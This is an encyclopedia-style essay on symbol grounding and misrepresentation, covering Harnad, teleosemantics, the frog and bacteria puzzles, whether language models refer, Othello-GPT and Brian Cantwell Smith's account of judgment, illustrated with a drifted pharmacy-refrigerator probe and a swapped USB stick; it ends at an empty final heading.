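# Grounded symbols and artificial systems that take their own representations as the truth

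## What grounding is, and what it is to take a representation as the truth

In cognitive science and artificial intelligence, grounding is whatever connects a system's symbols, readings or other internal states to the things they are about, apart from any interpretation by an outside reader. A working thermometer's reading is connected in this way to the air around the probe, but the word "cold" on a printed page is not connected to anything except by a reader. Since the 1980s, philosophers and computer scientists have argued about what this connection consists in and which machines have it.

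Grounding is separate from how a system responds when one of its internal states is wrong. Someone who sees 7 °C on a dial but feels warm air can doubt the dial. A machine that has only the dial has no basis for doubt, so it takes the reading as the truth, even if the reading is well connected to the world. Grounding and the ability to notice mistakes are easy to confuse, partly because people usually have both.

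### Representation, reference and error

A representation is a state of a system that stands for something and can be accurate or inaccurate. Symbols, sensor readings and beliefs are examples, and so are many of the vectors (long lists of numbers) that a neural network computes. In the encyclopedia entry *Mental Representation*, Martínez (2025) calls what a representation represents its "content". The content of a belief that a cab is approaching is that a cab is approaching, and the belief is accurate if one is. A mismatch is a difference between a representation's content and how things are.

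Single words refer to things, but only whole statements are true or false. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes reference as what lets a representation "hook onto" a thing in the world. The word "Paris" and a map of Paris both hook onto the same city. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad points out that "the cat is on the mat" has a truth value, while "cat" has only a referent.

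Any theory of representation has to allow for error, but the most obvious one, that a state represents whatever causes it, does not. Martínez gives the example of a red wall in ordinary light and a white wall under a hidden red bulb, which produce the same inner state. On the causal theory, that state represents "a red wall, or a white wall in red light", so it is correct in both cases. It can never be wrong, because anything that might have fooled the system becomes part of what the state represents. Martínez concludes that "linkage does not ensure aptness". The most popular line of research adds a function to the causal link. If the state's function is to indicate red walls, it is wrong about the white wall, even though the white wall caused it.

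### The symbol grounding problem

Older AI programs manipulated symbols by rules that depended only on the symbols' shapes, so the programs seemed to have no link to the world. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how such symbols could have a meaning that belonged to the system itself and did not come from the people who read its output.

Harnad imagines someone trying to learn Chinese as a second language from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more Chinese characters. The task may still be possible, since cryptologists decipher ancient languages in much this way, using a first language and what they know about the world. Harnad thinks it would be impossible for a learner with no first language, even one who had all of Chinese literature as well as the dictionary. A program that has only symbols is in the same position as this second learner.

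One reply is to connect the program to a camera. Harnad objects that most of the work would remain, since a camera delivers patterns of light and something still has to find the horse in them. His proposed mechanism therefore starts at the senses and builds up to language.

When a horse casts a pattern on the retina, the system keeps an analogue copy of it, which Harnad calls an iconic representation. By laying one copy over another, the system can tell whether two inputs differ, and by how much. It cannot yet identify them, because there are too many icons and they blend into one another, without marking a boundary between horses and mules.

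To identify a horse, the system needs a detector that discards most of each icon and keeps only the features that reliably distinguish horses from things it might confuse with them. Harnad calls the result a categorical representation. Some detectors may be innate, but the system has to learn most of them, and Harnad proposes a neural network to do the learning. The network receives icons and feedback about their correct names, and adjusts its weights until it sorts the icons correctly. The system then names the category with an arbitrary symbol, such as "horse".

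A list of names starts to become a language when the system combines them. If the system has detectors for what "horse" and "stripes" name, it can define "zebra" as "horse" plus "stripes", and someone who had never seen a zebra could use that definition to recognise one. "Zebra" is then grounded through the words that define it. In Harnad's view, the rest of the vocabulary can be grounded the same way, given a few logical words such as "not" and "all".

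Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that this mechanism solves the problem, though unlike Harnad they think that some language models already refer to things in the world. They find five senses of "grounding" in the literature: a tie between a representation and its referent, a tie between words and sensory states, ties among words, the common ground that speakers build up in conversation, and a link to a stored base of facts. Harnad's proposal, on their reading, ties words to sensory states. That connects one representation to another but doesn't explain how the sensory states come to be about horses. Harnad's 1990 answer was that the link from horse to retina to detector is purely causal and needs no interpreter. But as Martínez's two walls show, a purely causal link gives no sense in which the detector would be wrong about a well-painted donkey.

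Harnad never held that grounding was enough for meaning. The abstract of *Symbol Grounding is an Empirical Problem* (Harnad, 1993) says that "Grounding does not equal meaning". In that paper, the purpose of grounding is only to make the connection between symbol and object independent of an outside interpreter. A robot that picks out cats when it produces the symbol CAT will go on doing so whether or not anybody reads CAT as "cat". Harnad allowed that such a robot might still mean nothing by the symbol, and that it was logically possible for an ungrounded system to mean something. Harnad bet only that a robot with the full range of human abilities, verbal and bodily, would have a mind. A later encyclopedia entry with the same title as the 1990 paper, *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 2003), treats grounding as necessary but not sufficient for meaning, and suggests that consciousness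 might be what is missing.

Harnad's 1993 paper illustrates error with a world of mushrooms in which the edible and the mildy poisonous look nearly alike. A forager who eats the wrong one falls ill, and the illness retrains the detector that tells them apart. After a move to new territory, the old features may mislead, and the forager has to learn again. So grounded symbols can be wrong, sometimes for a long while. Harnad also accepts the philosopher Saul Kripke's suggestion that people might have first used the word "gold" for fool's gold, and he thinks they could still have gone on to identify the real metal. In these cases, the illness or a later discovery about the metal corrects the symbol.

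Harnad also invented the "peekaboo unicorn", a horse with a horn that vanishes whenever anyone tries to observe it with senses or instruments. He considers the term as grounded as "zebra", because the words that define it, such as "horse", "horn" and "vanish", are grounded. Yet a system that mistook an ordinary horse for a peekaboo unicorn could never discover its mistake.

### A refrigerator that is grounded and wrong

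An invented example shows the same separation in an ordinary machine, much simpler than anything Harnad had in mind. A pharmacy keeps medicines in a refrigerator that must stay between 2 and 8 °C. A probe measures the air temperature, a controller starts the compressor when the reading rises above 8 °C, and a log stores the readings. The probe has drifted over the years and now reads four degrees low, so the log shows 7 °C when the air is at 11 °C.

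The reading is grounded because it goes up by a degree when the air warms by a degree, whether or not anyone interprets the log. It is also false, because the pharmacy installed the probe to indicate the air temperature, and the air is not at 7 degrees.

Harnad would not call this a grounded symbol system, since the readings do not combine into anything like sentences. But adding sentences would not remove the error. Suppose the controller has the symbol "cold" for any reading below 8, the symbol "in stock" from a sensor on the shelf, and the symbol "fit to dispense" for "in stock" plus "cold". Like "zebra", "fit to dispense" inherits its grounding from the symbols that define it, and it also inherits the error.

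Nothing in the system can reveal that error. The reading is within the permitted range, so no alarm sounds. It also agrees with yesterday's readings, which were wrong by about the same amount. If the air passes 12 °C, the reading passes 8, the compressor starts and the reading falls, as it should. The medicines spoil and patients may suffer, but that harm doesn't feed back to the probe the way the forager's illness feeds back to the forager.

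The reading lacks what Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, calls answerability. An output is "answerable" to its target to the extent that a mismatch between the two can affect whether the system produces, accepts, corrects or withdraws it. Reynolds imagines two sources for the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". One is a calibrated assay, with logs, reference standards and later checks that could expose a mistake. The other is a language model working from text alone, which produces the figure because similar figures are common in reports of that type. The sentence has the same truth conditions in both cases and may be true in both, but only the assay makes it strongly answerable.

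Answerability comes in degrees, and the refrigerator's reading has a little of it. If the probe broke outright and logged 90 °C, the alarm would go off. A drift of four degrees goes undetected, though, because the log responds to the temperature but not to its own error in measuring it.

### Three ways to take a representation as ground truth

To take a representation as ground truth is to treat it as the standard that everything else has to fit. A system can come to do this in three ways.

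The refrigerator as it stands has one probe, and every check relies on it, so the system can't detect a mismatch, or at least not one of this size. "Treating as the standard" here describes how the parts are connected, and doesn't require the controller to have an opinion about the probe.

If we add a second, accurate probe, it reads 11. The software treats any second reading more than three degrees from the main one as a fault and discards it, so the system receives evidence of the mismatch but overrules it. The rule makes some sense, since second probes fail too and every system has to overrule some of its evidence. But this system takes the main reading as ground truth, because no readings from the second probe, over however many weeks, would change its conclusion.

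Suppose instead that the system's goal is to keep the logged figure between 2 and 8. It may have five good probes, all reading 11, and may store their readings and give them full weight when estimating the air temperature. It has still succeeded, because the goal is about the log and the logged figure is 7. If the figure rose to 9, altering the entry would serve the goal as well as cooling the air would.

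All three refrigerators look the same from outside, with warm air and a log of safe temperatures, but they need different repairs. If the refrigerator has only one probe, adding a second helps. If the software discards the evidence, someone has to change the rule that discards it. If the goal is about the log, neither repair helps until someone restates the goal so that it is about the air.

### What machine learning calls ground truth

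In machine learning, "ground truth" usually names a set of representations. The phrase has been used since the 1960s in remote sensing, where it means measurements taken at ground level to check what an aircraft or satellite seems to show. In machine learning, according to Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, it commonly means a dataset that people regard as holding the true values and use to train and evaluate a model. Those values are labels, and somebody had to choose how to assign them. Even measurement involves such choices. One catalogue of fresh craters on Mars counted a crater as fresh only if there were pictures of the spot from both before and after the impact, so some new craters were probably recorded as "not fresh" because there was no earlier picture.

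Another of their cases is a widely used dataset that sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous based on a field guide. Mushrooms of unknown edibility were classed as poisonous as a precaution, and no record survives of which ones they were. A classifier trained on this dataset is not harmed by poisonous mushrooms, and its goal is only to match the labels. If it correctly calls a mushroom of unknown edibility edible, the training procedure counts an error and pushes the classifier back towards the label.

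Högberg and colleagues conclude that every ground truth is a human construction. This is true of the labels, but a label can be wrong because whether a given mushroom is poisonous doesn't depend on what people call it. *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* (2025) describes a looser usage, in which ground truth is defined as whatever labels the labellers assign, without reference to any external truth. With synthetic data, the labels often come from another AI system.

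How much this matters in practice depends on how often the labels are wrong. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists re-examine six sets of test questions. On the three sets that draw on existing exercises and examinations, the physicists looked at 152 cases that had counted against GPT-5.6-Sol. They attributed 148 to defective questions, wrong reference answers or bad grading, and only four to mistakes by the model. The share of bad items across the tests must be far lower, because the audit covered only questions that the model had failed on every attempt, and a strong model's failures will include a disproportionate number of questions with bad answer keys. Still, where the key was wrong and the model right, the grader received evidence of the mismatch and went by the key anyway.

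### Correction without grounding

A system may also correct its records without being able to tell what they are about. For example, a hypothetical clerk copies temperatures from an instrument's log into a register, in a script the clerk cannot read. The clerk does not even know that they are numbers. After each entry, the clerk compares it with the log stroke by stroke and changes the register wherever the two differ. The clerk never treats the register as the standard, but its marks are as meaningless to the clerk as the characters in Harnad's dictionary.

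In *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, Stuart Armstrong (2020) describes a reader in a similar position, who has an encyclopaedia of the world written in Linear A, the undeciphered script of the Minoans. The book is full of information, but the reader can do almost nothing with it until they find a short bilingual text linking Linear A to English. The clerk makes the corrections without such a text.

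This case is weaker than the refrigerator case. The log the clerk corrects against is itself a representation. If the instrument has drifted and a slip of the pen happens to remove one of its errors, the clerk will put the error back. The marks are also connected to the world through the instrument, so the figures are grounded if the clerk, the register and the instrument count as one system.

Correction by shape is also crude. One of the graders that Ansari and colleagues examined gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had (√6/18)P, the same quantity in another form. The clerk would have "corrected" that answer too. So the clerk example supports only the modest claim that a system can keep one record faithful to another without understanding either. It is much less clear that a system with no grounding could correct its records against the world.

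The refrigerator is harder to explain away, but a defender of grounding can reply that grounding varies with circumstances. Armstrong calls an observer's estimate of how many people are in a room well grounded when the observer is in the room, and less so when a convincing humanoid robot is standing there in poor light. On this view, the drifted probe has lost some of its grounding, and the refrigerator is only an example of bad grounding. But the more accuracy is built into the meaning of "grounded", the less the word explains how a system becomes accurate or finds out when it is not.

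Others attribute the difference to what the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith calls deference, which means letting the world take precedence when a representation fails to fit it. Others attribute it to machinery for repair, or to what the system is trying to achieve. Some doubt that there is a difference, since every check a system can make produces another representation. The dispute is over whether a good enough connection to the world also enables a system to find its own representations wrong, or whether that requires something grounding does not supply.

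## The view that the right kind of grounding is enough

One answer is that the right kind of grounding is enough to make the world the standard for a system's states. Suppose grounding ties a representation to a thing and also determines when the representation is wrong. Then whether the system's states are accurate depends on how the world is, whatever the system or its makers believe. The refrigerator's log was false because the air was warm, and it would have been false even if nobody had found out.

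This view can also explain why representations are accurate as often as they are. An animal would do better without internal states that usually misled it, so evolution and learning tend to preserve the kinds that are accurate often enough to be useful.

The view is based on teleosemantics, a theory that derives a representation's content from its function. Not all supporters of the theory draw the view's full conclusion. Coelho Mollo and Millière use the theory to argue that some language models have states that are about the world, but they do not claim that these models have "any conception of truth or falsity".

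### From causes to functions

Teleosemantics grew out of the failure of a simpler idea, the crude causal theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* defines this as the view that a representation R represents Cs if and only if Cs cause Rs. Martínez's two walls showed why this leaves no room for error. If someone mistakes crumpled paper blowing down a street for a cat, then on this theory the paper becomes part of what their "cat" representation means.

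The crude theory fails even when nobody is mistaken. If a friend's story about a childhood dog reminds someone of a childhood cat, the theory implies that the thought of the cat is partly about dog stories, because a dog story caused it.

Teleosemantics replaces the bare cause with a function, in the biologist's sense. On the usual account, the function of a bodily part is whatever earlier parts of that type did that explains why the type still exists. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped past animals survive, so pumping is the function and the noise is a side effect. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping, which is why we can say it is failing. Having a function in this sense is a fact about history and implies nothing about what ought to happen. If a state has the function of indicating cats, it can fail in the same way, by occurring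 when there is only paper.

Both evolution and learning can supply functions. Human intentions cannot, at least if the theory is to explain how content first arose, because intentions already have content. The refrigerator's probe is therefore a derivative case. Its function is to indicate the air temperature because the pharmacy installed it for that, so its standard comes from people.

The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state of type R indicates C if, under certain background conditions, the probability of C given R is one. A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor in a neighbourhood where only visitors ring. It would no longer do so if people made doorbells out of nuts and squirrels began to ring them. Because indication cannot be false, Dretske distinguished it from representation, which can. Roughly, R represents C if selection or learning recruited R to indicate C and to cause some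 movement. A state recruited in one environment can therefore be wrong in another.

Ruth Millikan thought that Dretske was wrong to focus on how a representation is produced. On Millikan's theory, its content depends on the consumer, meaning whatever uses the representation. *Teleosemantics* (2016) applies this to a monkey's call, where one monkey produces the signal and another responds to it. The content of the call is the circumstance in which the response would help the second monkey survive. If hearers respond by climbing a tree, and climbing helps only when a leopard is nearby, the call means that a leopard is nearby. A call made when there is no leopard is false, even if nervous callers often make such calls.

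### What the frog's signal means

The standard example is a frog. In Cojocariu's version (*How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, 2023), a fly crosses the frog's visual field, cells in the retina fire and the tongue strikes. A frog whose detector fires at shadows, BB pellets or nothing goes hungry. Over many generations, the frogs whose detectors tracked flies left more descendants. So the signal has a function that involves flies, and the frog makes a mistake when a pellet sets it off.

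Evolutionary history alone doesn't seem to settle whether the frog's signal is about flies, food, or anything small, dark and moving. In the ponds where frogs evolved, nearly everything small, dark and moving was a fly, and nearly every fly was food, so frogs that caught one caught the others.

Millikan's approach favours "food" as the signal's meaning, because the systems that use the signal are there to feed the frog, and they do that only if the tongue brings back something nutritious. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) gives a related argument, following the philosopher Nicholas Shea. The frog reliably snaps at little black things, but that disposition lasted because the things were flies, or were nutritious, not because they were little and black. Karen Neander defended the remaining option, that the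 signal means something small, dark and moving. The visual system responds to those features, and a physiologist who examined a frog that had just snapped at a pellet would find no malfunction.

If Neander is right, the frog's signal was accurate, because the frog detected a small dark moving thing that unluckily was a pellet. So the textbook example of misrepresentation is an error on only two of the three readings. That is awkward for anyone who thinks grounding supplies the standard, since a standard ought to determine whether the textbook case is an error.

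Dretske found a similar difficulty in certain ocean bacteria. They contain tiny magnets that align with magnetic north and guide the bacteria down into mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upward to their death. If the magnets represent the oxygen-free mud, they have misrepresented it, but if they represent the local magnetic field, they have done so perfectly. A second sensor, for light, would not help, because the bacteria's internal state might then represent "magnetic north or reduced light".

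In 1986 Dretske proposed that a creature can represent something determinately only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it. Its internal state then couldn't be about any fixed list of nearby signals. But Barry Loewer pointed out that learning stops at death, which completes the list. The proposal also seemed to imply that innate senses have no content, and Dretske later stopped requiring learning for a state to have any content.

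The refrigerator raises the same puzzle. Its reading might be about the air or about the electrical state of the probe. If it is about the probe, the reading stayed true even as it drifted. The pharmacy's purpose settles what the refrigerator's reading is about, but bacteria and frogs have no installer whose purpose could settle what their internal states are about.

Philosophers have not agreed on a solution. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen attempts since Jerry Fodor pressed the objection in 1990, and describes a consensus that none of them is convincing. Frances Egan, in a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, holds that neither informational nor teleological theories pick out content as fine-grained as we suppose mental representations have. Schweizer, in *Conceptual Inversion and the Symbol Grounding Problem*, goes much further and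 abandons the idea that internal states are really about anything. On this view, a thermostat's metal strip "represents" the temperature only in the sense that we find it convenient to talk that way.

The frog doesn't force that conclusion, because teleosemantics does give its signal a standard of correctness, though an imprecise one. Even if nobody can say whether the signal means fly, food or small dark thing, it is clearly not about asteroids, and a detector that fires when nothing is there is wrong on every reading. But the standard tends not to settle the interesting cases, where something resembles the right thing closely enough to fool the system.

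### Whether language models refer

Language models are a hard case because many of them have learned only from text. In a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, a very clever octopus taps the telegraph cable between two English speakers stranded on separate islands. It learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the speakers. Its messages may look sensible, but the octopus has no way to connect the signal "coconut" with coconuts. Bender and Koller think a model trained only on text is in the same position.

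The vector grounding problem, as Coelho Mollo and Millière call it, is how lists of numbers that a model manipulates by algebra could refer to anything without relying on a reader to give them meaning. They distinguish five kinds of grounding and argue that only referential grounding, the tie between a representation and the thing itself, can solve the problem. The other four only connect one representation to another, whether a sensory state, another word, a speaker's thought or a database entry. Words such as "and" are exceptions, since their meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they allow.

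On this view, referential grounding has two conditions, both drawn from teleosemantics. First, an internal state must carry information about something in the world, possibly through a long chain of causes, and the system must use the state because of that information. Second, selection or learning must have given the state the function of carrying that information.

They think the first condition is easy to meet because the people who write the text live in the world, which shapes what they write. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think about it because a chain of speech and writing connects them to it, and a language model is one more link in that chain. In their 2026 restatement, they concede that a model differs substantially from the biological case because it depends completely on such links.

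Some philosophers think that a chain of this type is enough for reference. Rhee (2026) reports in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model's inputs are not bare strings of letters but strings with a history of referential use. Steffen Koch extends the idea to the names that models produce, using Saul Kripke's theory that a name keeps its reference as speakers pass it on. Kripke discussed people who know of Giuseppe Peano only that he discovered certain axioms of arithmetic, which were in fact Richard Dedekind's. They are still talking about Peano, so their belief about him is false, but inheriting the name's reference does not reveal the error. If models inherit reference in the same way, their statements can be false too.

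Rhee accepts the historical chain but thinks it leaves out how a model uses the reference. A model can keep Paris in France apart from Paris in Texas, and a chain going back to the first use of "Paris" doesn't explain how. Rhee proposes that reference works through a "referential profile", a structured set of descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences, social uses and practices of correction that together single something out. People build such profiles partly from perception and their own past. A model has at most a derivative version, which training produces by converting patterns in text into patterns among the model's numbers. The profile includes correction because one reason we take other people to be referring to Paris is that they accept corrections about it. So anyone who says that reference is enough, and explains reference as Rhee does, is already counting some of the ability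 to respond to error as part of reference.

The second condition, the right history of selection, is harder for a model to meet. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in existing text, and a widely repeated falsehood can be a perfect prediction. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mostly on preference tuning, a later stage in which people compare pairs of answers and an algorithm makes the preferred kind more probable. They imagine judges who rank answers only by how much truth and falsehood they contain. Internal states survive this tuning because they help the model give true answers, so they acquire the function of tracking the facts. A tuned model may still make things up, but on the teleosemantic account this means that such a state has failed to perform its function.

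The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that meaning should depend on a final step of fine-tuning, when models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive differs from having meaning. Many simple animals have meaningful internal states, and a small amount of training can introduce a standard that was not there before.

By the same reasoning, cameras and robot bodies don't guarantee reference. CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, was judged only on how well it matched them. In SayCan, a language model broke instructions into steps for a robot, but it was never trained on whether the robot's actions succeeded. Coelho Mollo and Millière see more promise in recent robot models whose training links perception and action to success.

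Cojocariu objects that preference tuning is nothing like the frog's history. A frog that misses the fly goes hungry, whereas a model that gets a fact wrong merely displeases a rater, so the model is connected to the world only through the rater. An indirect connection can be enough, as the uranium example shows. But the objection brings back the frog's problem. When the raters are right, the true answers are the same as the answers they believe to be true, just as the flies in the pond were the same as the small dark things, so it is unclear which the model was selected to give.

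A different challenge comes from Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, who argue that language models get round the grounding problem without solving it. They compare two routes from a person's question, h, to claims about the world. P_human(h) is the set of propositions that an ideally placed person could draw from reliable human writing. P_AI(h) is the set that a reader would draw from the model's output. The model's answer is sound when

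P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

and anything in the first set but outside the second is a hallucination. People also have a direct route to the world, through experience, and the model has none. It relies on content that people have already grounded.

This definition treats human writing as the ground truth, so a false claim counts as sound if reliable sources share it, and a claim they don't support counts as a hallucination even if it is true. That is a reasonable way to judge a tool for consulting human knowledge, but it doesn't refute Coelho Mollo and Millière, who agree that models are connected to the world through people. The two sides disagree about whether such a connection can give a model's states content of their own.

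### Othello-GPT

The best-known experimental evidence that text prediction can produce states about something beyond text comes from Othello-GPT, a small model from 2023. In the board game Othello, players take turns placing discs and flip any opposing discs they trap. The legal moves depend on who holds which squares, but a transcript lists only the moves. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT to predict moves from transcripts, without the rules or a picture of the board, and found that its internal activity still encoded the state of the board.

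Later in 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found directions in the model's activity that corresponded to "mine", "yours" and "empty" for each square, from the point of view of the player about to move. When they altered the activity so that a square changed from "yours" to "mine", the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. This showed that the model was using the encoding, since an encoding can be present without having any effect. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that training had given these states the function of tracking the board, because tracking it was an efficient way to predict moves.

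They also say that games are a special case, with fixed pieces and exact rules. A further limit is that the transcript completely determines the position, so the board never differed from its record. If a scorekeeper had written down the wrong square, the model would have had only the written move to work from. The experiment is good evidence that a model can build a representation of the situation behind a text, but much weaker evidence about what happens when the text is wrong.

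Williams offers a way to extend the question beyond games. Researchers often find that relations among a model's internal states mirror relations in the world, such as the similarities among colours. Such structural correspondences are easy to find, even between unrelated things. For example, distances in a frog's brain might happen to match distances among asteroids. For a correspondence to ground content, the system has to exploit it, which means its processing must be sensitive to the internal relations and its success must depend on how well they match the relations in the world.

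Williams discusses a study by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick that bears on the sensitivity. Models that answered "Warsaw" when asked for the capital of Poland did so partly by adding a particular vector, and adding the same vector while the model was processing "China" pushed it towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases. Where it worked, the model might have been using facts about capitals or only facts about which words occur together. A country's capital can differ from the city most often mentioned with it, since "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". Williams suggests adjusting a model's internal states towards each pattern in turn and seeing which adjustment improves its performance more.

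What counts as better performance depends on how a model is trained. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone knew. A model trained only to predict text would still succeed by answering "Warsaw", because people would still write that. The same answer would be a failure for a model tuned to give true answers. On Williams's account, the standard for the first model is the text, while the standard for the second is at least partly the facts.

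### A standard for a system and a standard it uses

The tuned model would still answer "Warsaw". That answer would be wrong by the standard its training established, even if nothing in the model registered the error. The main objection to the view that grounding is enough is that a system can be subject to a standard it doesn't use, as a driver who has missed the sign is still subject to the speed limit. If the frog's signal means "food", a pellet makes it false, but the frog may snap at the next pellet too. Natural selection, rather than the frog, acted on the difference between flies and pellets, by removing frogs that made too many mistakes.

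In a small example, Nanda and colleagues flipped a square in Othello-GPT's internal board so that it no longer matched the game in the transcript. The model's predictions followed the altered board. The internal board was correct only if it matched the game, and the mismatch went uncorrected. This doesn't show that the model could never have caught the error, because the experiment tested whether the encoding affected predictions, and a change made in the middle of a computation may leave little chance to recover.

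Coelho Mollo and Millière give what may be the clearest argument for the objection, though they use it for another purpose. They imagine a "Swamp LLM", an untrained model whose random starting values happen to match those of a fully trained one. On their theory, the trained model's states have content and the Swamp LLM's do not, because the Swamp LLM has no training history. Yet the two would produce the same outputs from the same inputs, so if one withdrew an answer when shown contrary evidence, the other would too. The trained model's ability to do this therefore depends only on its present mechanism, and the history that gives its states their content makes no further difference.

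*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises a related worry by asking whether language models could be just as successful without referential grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept that they could, since they treat the quality of outputs and their meaning as separate issues. This possibility is harder to accept for someone who wants grounding to explain how a system finds its own mistakes.

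The teleosemanticist's best reply is that a system that learns from error already uses the standard. When Harnad's mushroom forager falls ill, the illness changes its detector. Such a detector has its function only because past mismatches altered it, so the standard could not have come to apply unless something used it. The distinction between having a standard and using one is then much less sharp for learned representations than for the frog's inherited ones. The history also explains why the mechanism for responding to errors exists, whereas in the Swamp LLM that mechanism exists by coincidence.

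This reply works for a system that is still learning. It works less well for one that has stopped, because a standard used during learning may not be used afterwards. It also leaves open what used the standard. In preference tuning, raters compare the model's answers with what they know of the world and an algorithm adjusts the model, so the raters, algorithm and model together use the standard. When the tuning ends, the model keeps its function but no longer has raters comparing its answers with the world.

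The refrigerator can also have this kind of history. A technician might recalibrate its probe against the air temperature every January. By December the probe may be three degrees off. It still has the same function, but having that function doesn't make the technician come back early.

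## The view that the system itself must defer to the world

The technician holds the refrigerator's probe to a standard that the refrigerator itself does not use. Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist who died in 2025, thought that a system can understand what its representations are about only if the system itself holds them to a standard and defers to the world when they don't fit it. He had already written of "epistemic deference to the world" in *On the Origin of Objects* (1996), in a passage that *Cutting-Edge Equivocation* quotes.

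Brian Cantwell Smith developed this view in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which argues that neither deep learning nor any successor yet proposed would lead to genuine intelligence. On this view, a system's states could have the right causes and history, and the system could still be unable to treat those states as possibly wrong.

### Reckoning, judgment and registration

Smith distinguishes two kinds of intelligence. He calls the first "reckoning", a word he takes from Thomas Hobbes. A reckoning system manipulates representations but cannot itself hold them accountable to the world. We can interpret its outputs as being about the world, but the system has no grasp of whether they represent it correctly. Even so, Mitchell (2026), in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, credits reckoning with gold medals in mathematics competitions and the prediction of protein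 structures.

Reckoning lacks judgment. Keer (2022), in *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*, quotes the book's definition of judgment as the kind of understanding that can take objects to be objects, distinguishes appearance from reality, and defers.

Taking objects to be objects is difficult. Early AI researchers assumed that the world comes already divided into things with clear properties, so a programmer only had to supply the symbols. Smith's counterexample, as Paul Taylor retells it in the London Review of Books, is Georgian Bay in Ontario. A map shows its islands with sharp outlines, but an aerial photograph also shows the rock under the water, which makes it hard to say where one island stops or how many there are. Smith uses "registering" to mean finding the world intelligible as objects, properties and relations. He thinks neural networks made real progress at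 registering the world because they work from fine detail and do not need ready-made categories.

Smith's Scientific American article *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence* lists what judgment requires beyond registration. The system must be directed at the world itself, not only at the representations it receives as inputs. It must be able to tell appearance from reality and must defer to reality. It must also have something at stake and care about what it is thinking about. A passage that Mitchell quotes from the book adds that the system must take itself to be a knower.

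Smith imagines a cup of coffee that seems to leap two inches into the air. He would not believe it, and would suspect that he had blinked, that someone had jostled the desk, that there was an earthquake, or that what he had just drunk was not coffee. Since impossible things do not happen, he would take what he saw as evidence of a mistake and try to find the mistake.

This may seem an odd example of deference, because Smith overrules his own eyes in favour of something he already believes. The pharmacy's software did much the same when it discarded the second probe's readings, but it simply carried on, whereas Smith treats the conflict as a problem to solve. He accepts that he may be wrong, and even that his whole way of registering the world may need replacing. He also denies that a world model is enough for judgment, however good it is, because a system that could interpret events only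 in its model's terms could never find fault with those terms.

### The swapped USB stick

If the problem is that computers deal only in representations, one remedy is to put them in direct contact with things. Between the eras of symbolic AI and neural networks, the 4E movement ("embodied, embedded, extended, enacted") stressed a system's interaction with its immediate surroundings. Smith thought this important but insufficient, and Keer quotes his argument at length.

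A user clicks a button that tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A. Ordinarily the computer does so, which can make it seem directed at that particular stick. But if a trickster swaps the stick for another just before the computer carries out the command, the computer copies the file to the trickster's stick. Smith's complaint is that the computer not only errs but has no means of distinguishing the description "what is in the drive" from the particular object that fits it at that moment. When the computer copies the file, the right stick and the wrong one need not differ physically in any way it can detect.

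The computer is in direct contact with the second stick, since it is writing data onto it, but that contact does not determine which stick the user meant. The computer's own representation is accurate in a sense, because it stands for whatever is in slot A, and the file went there. The example of the frog and the pellet raised the same difficulty.

A person who didn't see the swap would be fooled too, so the argument must be about how a system with judgment could understand the swap if it learned of it, not about whether it would notice. If the owner heard about the swap an hour later, they would conclude that the file had gone to the wrong place and look for the original stick. The computer's copy would still count as a success if the computer received the same news, because its task was to copy the file to the slot.

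Smith concludes that representation exists to hold systems accountable to things beyond their immediate causal reach, partly through "a vast network of social practices". Keer connects this with the 1996 book's idea that representation happens in the "middle distance", neither tied to the immediate situation nor cut off from it.

An engineer might reply to Smith that many USB sticks have a serial number that a computer can read. If the software stored the number when the user chose the stick and checked it again before copying, it would reject the trickster's stick. Even without a number, pulling out a stick breaks an electrical connection, and software that recorded such breaks would have some evidence of a possible swap. So nothing about computers in general prevents them from telling the two sticks apart. But both remedies depend on a record of the past, and Smith could accept them as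 examples of what representation is for.

The trickster can give the second stick the same number, and the software will copy the file as before. The software has replaced "the stick in the drive" with "the stick in the drive that reports this number", and the wrong object can fit that description too. A secret key inside the stick would make the trick harder, but "the stick that holds this key" is another description of the same kind.

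That complaint alone would also apply to people, who recognise their belongings by a scratch or a blue cap and can be fooled by a good copy. But an owner uses the scratch as evidence of which stick is theirs, whereas for the software, being the right stick just means having a matching number. If somebody polished the scratch away, the owner would still have the same stick, and if two sticks had the same scratch, the owner would look for another way to tell them apart.

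A programmer could narrow that difference. The software might track several signs of identity, such as the stick's serial number, the files already on it and the times it was removed, and hold off copying when they conflict. It would then be treating each sign as something that could be wrong. A serial-number check alone doesn't meet Smith's demand, but more elaborate checks could plausibly come closer.

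### The moon over Thule

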